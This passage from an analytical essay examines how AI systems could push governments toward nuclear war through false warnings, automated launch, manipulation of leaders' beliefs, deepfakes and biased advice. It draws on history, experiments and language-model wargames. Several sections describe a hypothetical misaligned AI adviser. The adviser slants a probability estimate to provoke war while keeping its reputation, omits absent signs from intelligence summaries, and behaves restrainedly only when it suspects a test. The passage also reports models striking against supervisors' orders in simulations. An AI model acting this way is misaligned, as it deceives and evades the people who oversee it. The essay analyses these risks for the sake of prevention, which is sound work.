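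The share choosing to strike is probably a poor guide to what a president would do. The participants knew that nobody would die, and some may have wanted to see what happened next. They were also given a menu of strikes. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports that many people choose "no launch" when researchers explicitly offer it, but most retaliate when it is missing. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) raises a similar concern, that the small cues that steer supermarket shoppers might also affect leaders in a nuclear crisis.

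But a real president would also get a menu of strike options. The "black book" that aides carry wherever the president goes is so condensed that a former military aide compared it to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president may decide to wait, and an adviser may point this out, but the book consists of prepared attacks. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the way choices are presented affects decisions than of how often presidents would strike. Adding a clearly marked option to wait would take very little effort.

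### Letting others decide in advance

Pre-delegation is meant to stop an enemy from preventing retaliation by killing the leader or cutting communications. In 1956 President Eisenhower allowed air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. By 1959 he had extended such authority to certain commanders facing a major attack, if they had no time or means to reach him.

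Knight-Boyle describes how the risks of delegating launch authority became clearer in the 1960s. In 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war if he could not reach the president. Until 1968, standing orders code-named "Furtherance" called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if China had nothing to do with the attack. President Johnson revised the orders on the unanimous recommendation of his advisers. The last publicly known formal American pre-delegation, which let NORAD's commander use low-yield weapons in air defense, seems to have ended in 1992.

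Britain handles the same problem with sealed letters. Each prime minister writes instructions that are kept in a safe on every missile submarine, and the captain opens them only if he concludes that the government no longer exists. He would have to infer this from a lack of communication, after checking for signs of life in Britain.

When a leader has delegated launch authority to commanders in advance, a deceiver has fewer people to fool, and those people have less access to the best information. The deceiver might not even have to fake an attack on the whole country if it could convince a commander that the leader was dead or unreachable.

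The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand", so that it could retaliate even if an attack cut off its leaders. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once people had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and the communications link to the leadership was dead, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but its present form is secret.

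Perimeter, often called a doomsday machine, was in some ways safer than launch on warning. It waited for physical signs of an explosion, so false missile tracks on a screen would not have triggered it. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, argued that it reduced the pressure on leaders to act on an uncertain warning, since they knew that retaliation would follow if they waited and the attack was real. Its weak point was the officer in the bunker, who would have had to decide with no superior to consult and every reason to believe that his country had been destroyed. The political scientists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a similar system because new weapons leave too little time to respond.

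### Automation as a way to threaten

States may also want to automate launches to make their threats more believable. A threat to launch a nuclear attack on a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that fear of retaliation would not stop a computer from launching, so giving it the decision might persuade an opponent that the threat is real.

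Researchers tested the idea on about 800 British citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Everyone read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia and President Putin vaguely warns NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft. In the next version, he explicitly threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses them. Either he keeps the launch decision for himself, or an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect NATO's missiles or aircraft. Each citizen saw one of these explicit threats, and the MPs saw both.

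The first group of citizens put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin controlled it. Automation also raised the share strongly opposed to defying the threat from 10.9 to 20 percent, and the perceived chance of an accidental launch by about 13 points. These participants read a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, which may have exaggerated the effect. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the second group. Automated threats were still more credible, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

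The MPs' answers were less dramatic.

| MPs' average answers | Vague threat | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO acts | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying the threat, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | Not measured | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation barely changed how likely the MPs thought a nuclear attack was, and the difference in accident risk was not significant either. It made them somewhat less willing to defy the threat, by 0.18 points on the scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have found it easier to justify to voters a decision to back down. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they summarize the experiment as showing that automated threats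 were more credible and made people more willing to back down. That fits the results for the first group of citizens but is too strong for the MPs.

The survey asked about an imaginary war, and its answers show how targets might react, not whether any government would build such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building one, and several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of the decision to launch. Still, the results suggest that a government could have a reason to remove human judgment even if it understood the danger. In the scenario, a mistaken or forged sensor reading of NATO aircraft over Estonia would trigger a nuclear launch, and no officer in Petrov's position would be there to question it.

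## Changing what leaders believe about an enemy

A government can also reach a nuclear decision because its leaders believe something false about an enemy, even if every sensor works and every order is genuine. Threat perception is what a leader believes about an enemy's intentions and capabilities. An AI system could manipulate it by forging information, or by choosing which true information the leader sees, until the enemy seems about to attack or too dangerous to leave alone.

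A false launch warning has to fool people for only minutes, but officers use that time to check it against other sensors. Manipulating what leaders believe about an enemy can go on for weeks or years and requires no access to military systems, since much of what leaders know about a foreign country reaches them through news, staff papers and conversation. Waiting half an hour to see whether warheads land would disprove a false warning, but not the belief that an enemy means to destroy the country someday. However, manipulation is much less certain to lead to war. A frightened leader may build more weapons, make threats, open negotiations or do nothing, and has months in which to discover the mistake.

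Manipulation could also make a later false warning more believable, because a leader who already expects an attack needs less evidence to conclude that one has begun. The manipulator may not want a war. The nuclear analyst Ankit Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, points out that the third party in a catalytic scheme sometimes wants only a crisis it can benefit from. That crisis could still escalate beyond what the third party intended.

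### RYaN, a search for signs of attack

The best historical case is RYaN, an operation that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began in 1981. No one had set out to deceive Soviet leaders. The KGB's head, Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader in 1982, feared that the West might strike without warning, and the operation was named for the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB sent lists to its officers abroad of signs that might precede such a strike, such as lights burning late in ministry buildings, and ordered them to report any they saw.

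Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs because Moscow had asked for them. An editorial note by State Department historians, posted by the National Security Archive, mentions his account of how these reports reinforced the fears in Moscow that had prompted the request.

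Accurate reports can mislead leaders about an enemy if they omit the warning signs that did not appear. Suppose the KGB watched for 100 signs, each with a 10 percent chance of appearing in a peaceful month and a 20 percent chance in a month when the West was preparing an attack. About ten signs would appear in a peaceful month. Each one doubles the odds that an attack is being prepared, so ten of them, if independent, multiply the odds by about 1,000. But each of the 90 absent signs lowers the odds slightly, and all 100 observations together cut the odds to about one fortieth of what they were. An analyst who saw only the ten positive reports, and did not account for the absent signs, would conclude every month that war was close.

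RYaN also had a computer model. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes a database of 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, including signs reported by agents. The model predicted that Soviet power would fall to 45 percent of American power by 1984. It is unclear how much anyone relied on this figure, and Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, doubted that the Soviet computer plans would ever work. Still, the model put a number on a fear that had already shaped people's choice of factors.

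An AI system that summarized intelligence could deliberately produce the same effect by leaving out the signs it had looked for and not found. Checking each statement would not reveal the omission, because every statement would be true, so someone would have to ask what else the system had looked at.

### Able Archer 83

In early November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which staffs rehearsed the steps toward using nuclear weapons. That autumn's exercises had new features. The United States flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe on 170 flights under radio silence, commanders moved to an alternate headquarters, and some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

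The Soviet military reacted more strongly to this exercise than to earlier ones. It flew more than 36 intelligence missions and grounded its other flights for about a week, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them. In East Germany, fighter-bomber regiments received orders to arm one squadron each and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied to all the regiments there, at least 108 aircraft were on alert.

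Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, learned of the East German alert during the exercise. His commander asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces. Perroots said the evidence was insufficient, and the commander did not raise it. Weeks later Perroots saw a report that the Soviet alert had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote in 1989 that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known this. Fuller and more accurate intelligence might have made the situation more dangerous, because an American alert would have looked to Soviet leaders like the attack they were watching for.

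People still disagree about how close this came to war. In May and August 1984, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict and that their talk of war was propaganda. The May estimate described it as aimed mainly at discrediting American policies and building pressure for peace abroad. The analysts argued in part that Moscow had put only selected air units on alert, and would probably have alerted more forces if it expected an attack. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board disagreed in 1990, after reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews. It had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and wrote that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". Jones and colleagues consider the board's report the strongest evidence that the danger was real.

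The State Department historians accept that the Soviet military reacted unusually, but find it unclear whether anyone in the Soviet leadership believed the exercise was cover for a first strike. They also point out that the board relied on information from Gordievsky that analysts did not have in 1984. The historian Simon Miles went further in his 2020 article "The War Scare That Wasn't", arguing that Moscow never expected an imminent attack. In January 1984, Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on President Reagan's staff, thought Soviet leaders were not very nervous about war in the near future but were very nervous about the military balance in five or ten years.

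There seems to be good evidence of a general and growing fear in Moscow, but the evidence that anyone there was close to ordering a strike is weak, and the most relevant Soviet records are not public. The case therefore supports the claim that a nuclear power's own reporting system can lead it to badly misjudge its enemy for years. It gives much less support to the claim that such a misjudgment leads to war.

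The scare also shows that fear can lead to talks. According to the National Security Archive, Reagan called the events "really scary" when he read a CIA memo on the Soviet reactions in June 1984, and he wrote in that period that he would like to explore the matter with the Soviets "face to face". Robert McFarlane, his former national security adviser, later denied that the scare had changed policy and said Reagan had long planned to return to diplomacy in his second term.

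### Channels and checks

An AI system could reach a leader's beliefs in at least five ways.

| Channel | What the AI system could do | Main check | Weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged media | Fabricate a speech, recording or news story | The supposed speaker denies it, and experts examine it | A real plotter would also deny it |
| Intelligence summaries | Select, combine or invent findings | Analysts trace each claim to its source | Readers rarely do this when a report looks normal |
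| Human advisers | Shape the papers that advisers rely on | Advisers with different interests disagree | They may all rely on the same summaries |
| Personal conversation | Persuade the leader or somebody close to the leader | Few outsiders get a leader's time | Leaders and their staff use chatbots too |
| Public opinion | Spread hostile claims widely | Journalists refute them, and leaders can ignore the mood | Some leaders need public support to stay in office |

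The standard example of the first of these is an invented story about Israel from December 2016. A website called AWD News quoted an Israeli defense minister as threatening to destroy Pakistan if it sent ground troops to Syria. NDTV reported that Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too".

The forgery was poor, since the story quoted Moshe Ya'alon as if he were still at Israel's defence ministry. IBTimes UK's *Pakistan defence minister issues nuclear threat against Israel* notes that he had left in May. A phone call or a web search would have exposed the error, but Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, apparently tried neither. However, he only posted a message, and no public report describes any change in Pakistan's nuclear or other forces. He could not have ordered a launch alone, and Pakistan and Israel were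 not in a crisis.

Web searches can also mislead. NTI found that the top Google result for "Romania nuclear weapons" was an invented story about American bombs moving there from Turkey. Denials were further down, and the fake reports far outnumbered them. These reports appeared before AI systems could write thousands like them.

### Deepfakes

Deepfakes are convincingly altered or invented videos, images and recordings. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist, argued that they are an overlooked nuclear danger in a Foreign Affairs essay, also listed on QOSHE as *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025). Much of the debate is about whether machines might get authority to launch nuclear weapons. The United States has promised to keep a human in that decision, but Dumbacher argues that forged information could still deceive that person. She cites a 2022 video in which President Zelensky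 of Ukraine seemed to tell Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and a fake 2023 broadcast in which President Putin seemed to announce a full mobilization. In her extreme scenario, a deepfake convinces a leader that an enemy's first strike is under way. She wants people to keep control of early warning systems until engineers can prevent AI from inventing or misreading facts.

Neither of her examples shows a deepfake influencing a government. Zelensky answered the same day with a video of his own, and the Kremlin denied that Putin had given any such speech. Both forgeries briefly misled some of the public, but a head of state has better ways to check a speech, including calling the person who supposedly gave it. The first-strike scenario also seems the hardest to bring about, because a video of an attack would have to match satellite and radar data.

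A forged recording of a private conversation, such as enemy generals discussing a surprise attack, would be hard for a spy agency to check. The agency could not ask the generals without revealing its source, and their denial would prove nothing. But a leader who has learned to doubt recordings may also dismiss a real offer to stop fighting.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

The CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes the clearest recent case. During the war with Iran in spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

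An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, which relays CNN's account. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely and found the error.

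Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That seems too strong, because boarding a ship is many steps away from a nuclear exchange, and China might have only protested. The account rests on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. The chatbot made a mistake and had no known goal of causing a conflict. But if the account is right, the chatbot's false claim reached an armed operation because it arrived in a familiar format, and it was checked very late. An AI trying to plant a false report would have had the same advantages.

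Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that, even without misalignment, current AI systems could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation spirals and flooding leaders with information during a crisis.

People tend to give more weight to evidence that fits what they already believe, and leaders who have too much information fall back on whatever they believed at the start. In an escalation spiral, each side takes precautions that the other sees as preparations for attack, as American and Soviet officers might have done in 1983 if Perroots had advised an alert. The psychologist Slovic also studied psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to grow with the number of victims. Numbing could make it easier to order a strike that kills millions, though it would not make an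 enemy look more threatening.

A misaligned AI could exploit all of these and would have little need to invent new ones, so a war it had encouraged might later look like an ordinary human blunder.

### What persuasion experiments measured

The best evidence on whether AI systems can change minds in conversation comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), with 6,923 volunteers and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each volunteer rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without knowing which, and rated it again. A control group talked to an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

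AI systems shifted people's views about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, and the debaters chose the topics and prepared for hours.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
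| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they say. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, and their lead over the coached debaters then disappeared. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and volunteers could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

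In the fourth experiment, volunteers could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted the volunteers again in September 2026, the AI systems' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

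### From volunteers to a head of state

No published experiment has tested persuasion on a head of state with rival advisers, so any conclusion about one rests on several further assumptions.

The AI system would first need the leader's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to spend 15 minutes reading and replying to an AI's messages, and they list access as one of the main barriers to AI persuasion in the real world. The system could reach a leader's staff much more easily, since three million American military and civilian personnel are due to receive AI tools. The experiments are therefore more relevant to staff who write briefings than to leaders who receive them.

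The leader's opinion would also have to be open to change. Many volunteers had probably never thought much about the policies they discussed, whereas a president has heard about the main enemy for years. Among volunteers who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent ended up supporting it after discussing it with the AI systems. But the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among volunteers who knew more about the issue.

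The volunteers heard only one side, which is probably the most important difference between their situation and a president's. A president's advisers would dispute a claim that China was about to attack, and some would have career reasons to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared AI only with human persuaders who were strangers to the volunteers, and they caution that AI may not outperform people whom the listener knows and trusts. But advisers' objections don't always stop a false claim. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. Some intelligence officers doubted him, but the US secretary of state presented his story to the United Nations. It fitted what the government already believed, and the government had other reasons for wanting the war.

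A 13-point shift that disappears within months could still matter in a crisis, when it would only have to last a few days. It would be useless for building up hatred of an enemy over years unless repeated conversations renewed it, which nobody has tested.

Finally, belief would have to lead to action. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs almost nothing, while ordering a nuclear strike could lead to the destruction of a leader's own country. A leader who became 13 points more suspicious of an enemy would in most cases still not order a strike. The experiments make it quite plausible that AI systems could sway the assessments of many officials at once, but they provide very little evidence about whether anyone could talk a president into a first strike.

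### Fears that already exist

Manipulation works best on fears that have some basis, as Soviet leaders' fears did in 1983. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* lists among the new dangers they faced the Pershing II missiles that the United States was about to place in Europe, which had a flight time to Moscow of five to six minutes, and Reagan's plan for missile defense.

The obvious fear for a misaligned AI to exaggerate today is the loss of second-strike capability, since a state that expects to lose it has a reason to strike early. In a 2018 article on the World Economic Forum's site, researchers described AI that combines drone, satellite and social media data into a complete picture of an enemy's forces. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, said that autonomous systems "don't need to kill people to undermine stability". Such a surveillance system could cause this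 fear even if it didn't work, because the threatened state cannot inspect it. If an AI system overstated what the enemy could see, its claims would be hard to disprove, since the people who know the truth work for the enemy.

The other fear concerns AI itself. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every field, would let one state dominate all others. States that believe this have a reason to go to war before a rival builds AGI, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use its advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to build AGI could dominate the rest, but the belief could start a war even if it is false.

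In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter each other from seeking such dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for control through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, escalating to bombing data centers. The proposal has some appeal, because damaging a data center is a far smaller act than a nuclear strike, and states that agree in advance on what they will not tolerate may avoid a sudden panic.

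Avoiding war depends partly on each state judging its rivals' AI progress correctly, which is harder than counting missiles. Satellites can spot a missile silo, but they can't show what the computers in a data center are training. Governments would rely on spies, leaks and analysis, much of it probably done with AI. A misaligned AI that overstated a rival's lead could then prompt an attack on the rival's data centers. The rival would know that its project was nowhere near a breakthrough, so it might mistake the attack for the start of a larger war.

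## AI advisers in a nuclear crisis

During the war with Iran, an analyst's use of a chatbot led the United States to send armed personnel toward a Chinese ship. An AI system could similarly distort a nuclear decision if officers and leaders relied on its advice in a crisis. Governments keep much of their current use of AI secret. Evidence on how people treat AI advice comes from experiments with volunteers and cadets, and evidence on what AI systems would recommend comes mostly from games.

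### Where AI stands in nuclear command in 2026

The Federation of American Scientists report summarizes a February 2026 roundtable at which more than 60 specialists sorted the uses of AI in nuclear forces into eight kinds.

| Kind of use | Example | Publicly known status |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Simulating explosions and the aging of warheads | Possible; the specialists thought it less risky |
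| Situation monitoring | Combining data from many sensors | In use for intelligence and surveillance |
| Decision-making | Advising the president or commanders | No confirmed use; the specialists saw extreme risk |
| Planning | Drafting war plans and choosing targets | In use for conventional war |
| Communications | Routing messages | No confirmed use for launch orders |
| Diagnostics and maintenance | Predicting equipment failures | In use |
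| Force management | Training and logistics | In use for training simulators |
| Force direction | Anything from sturdier links to automatic launch | No confirmed use |

In nuclear command, armed forces have deployed AI mostly in peripheral roles. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that its nuclear projects include AI for protecting NC3 against cyberattack. Conventional forces have gone much further. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US Central Command reportedly made heavy use of the Maven Smart System in the war with Iran, which gave senior commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days. A president considering nuclear use during such a war would therefore see a picture of the fighting that AI had helped to assemble, even if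 no AI system had any role in nuclear command.

The two may also become more closely linked. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for linking all its forces through shared data, and using AI to interpret that data, includes connecting nuclear command. This is a plan, and in 2025 the Government Accountability Office was still urging the Pentagon to set up a way to measure progress on the wider project.

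Claims about AI in Russian and Chinese nuclear forces are less well supported. Russia has announced Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, but Michael Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that people disagree about how real it is and how close it is to entering service. Russian sources have also speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. China keeps secret how it uses AI in its nuclear forces.

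People often sum up American policy as "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications). Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, calls this "profoundly wrong" in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He thinks AI has to be used throughout the system, including in early warning, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. On that view, an AI adviser is acceptable as long as a person makes the final choice. The roundtable was more worried about AI advice, and recommended that tools introduced for support work should not gradually take on higher-risk roles without new tests and new approval.

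### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability justifies, even when it conflicts with one's own judgment or other evidence. It causes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is good.

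People have died in war both when automated systems made errors and when people rejected correct information from them. In 2003, errors in the Patriot air defense system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected a correct reading from the ship's combat system.

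*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds they had ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each. They gave a first answer, and in most rounds then received a recommendation, which they could follow or ignore. It came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and both were described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Whether the recommendation was right or wrong was random.

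People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias leveled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. The sample included few experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the results are better evidence about beginners than about specialists.

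A small amount of AI knowledge is probably what most senior officials have. Soldiers may do better. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong on an easy round, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8 percent of cases, and the public in 18 percent. (The paper's headline figures, 3.9 and 9 percent, are lower because they seem to count rounds with correct advice as well.)

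Kahn and colleagues credit the cadets' training, but they cannot prove this, because the cadets were also better at the task before they got any advice (77 percent correct in practice, against 52 percent for the other group) and the two surveys were three years apart. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because the number of rounds counted matches all the easy rounds with AI advice, which would include those where the person's first answer already agreed with the AI's and there was nothing to change.

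The cadets did respond to the adviser's reputation, changing their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as well tested. That is sensible, and it is what the Army wants, but it also gives a trusted adviser more influence when it is wrong. A 2016 review of earlier experiments, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors from relying too much on an aid when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

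These experiments differ from a nuclear crisis in several ways. Nobody can look up whether an enemy intends to attack the way they can check an aircraft's wing shape against a picture. The experiments also tested only errors of commission, while an adviser could mislead a government by leaving something out. The participants decided alone in seconds, whereas a president has advisers and at least a few minutes.

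### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have been putting language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries since at least 2024. Fujimoto and Benz summarize the early work. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, and all of them escalated, sometimes suddenly, though violent and nuclear choices were rare. In 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behavior in 12 newer models, and some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

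The most detailed games since then are in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement, and both sides moved at the same time. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

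| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Nuclear signaling | Use of tactical weapons | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of games. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents caused the other two by pushing GPT-5.2 past the already extreme options it had picked. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, and no model ever chose any of them. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down 25 percent of the time.

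GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it always used them and won six of eight. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may not be in another, so safety tests should vary the time pressure. However, the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from the effects of other parts of those scenarios.

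*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 short scenarios written by two specialists in international relations, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers filled in different countries as the decision-maker, sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, and gave each version to every model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

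The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear force ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Actual nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

Small changes in the question affected the results. In otherwise identical situations, the average rate was 31 percent when the country was North Korea and 10 percent when it was the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Repeating a question could also change the answer. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and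 on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The language and framing of the question can matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of nine models in an invented contest over a resource called "oranium". Only one side had nuclear weapons, and using them won the game, which made launching attractive. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine played once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

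GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games but almost never in the benchmark. Part of the gap comes from counting whole games, each of which involved about 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision had a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include at least one use, which is half of the 95 percent Payne found. The rest probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models were trying to win, faced an opponent that was also escalating, and in some scenarios were told that the opportunity might not come again.

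A model is not misaligned just because it fires nuclear weapons in a game. It was given a scenario with winners and losers and played it, as people do in strategy games without raising doubts about their character. Xu and colleagues also saw strikes against a supervisor's orders, which are more worrying because disobedience is closer to what misalignment means, but those also took place in a simulation.

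Judging whether a model is too aggressive requires knowing what people would do in the same game, but neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis, though that game had no nuclear options. Human volunteers are not reliably peaceful either, as most of those who played the president in Weiner and Kütt's simulation chose to strike. Leaders have faced too few severe nuclear crises for the historical record to provide the missing comparison.

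Good results in these tests are little reassurance about a misaligned AI, because a system that hid its goals could give restrained answers whenever it suspected a test. In a real crisis, it could describe the situation in a way that made people think of a strike themselves, which could be more effective than recommending one.

### An adviser that is right for years

Suppose an intelligence agency has used an AI adviser for five years, and all 1,000 of the adviser's assessments that analysts could later check were right. Then, during a crisis, satellite images show an enemy's mobile missile launchers leaving their bases. This could be an exercise, a precaution or preparation for an attack. The adviser estimates a 20 percent chance of an attack. Because a war would serve its goals, it reports 60 percent, citing only real images.

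A war that followed would be AI-induced, but observers could not distinguish this adviser from an honest one that had misjudged the launchers. If no attack came, the report would not look like a mistake, since an event with a 60 percent chance fails to happen 40 percent of the time, so the adviser could keep its reputation and try again.

The record of 1,000 correct reports is strong evidence that the adviser is competent, since one that was wrong even 1 percent of the time would have almost no chance of achieving it. But the record is no evidence that the adviser is honest, because one waiting for the right moment to deceive the agency would have produced the same reports. If the agency thought at the beginning that there was a 1 percent chance of such deception, it should still think so after five years, though its staff would probably have stopped thinking about it.

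Several checks might still catch the slanted report.

Analysts could trace the AI adviser's claims back to their sources. This would catch an invented image, but not the error here, which is only in how the adviser weighs the evidence.

Officers could ask another company's model, which might well disagree. But in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly on escalation. Officers who saw models disagree every day would have little reason to treat one more disagreement as a warning.

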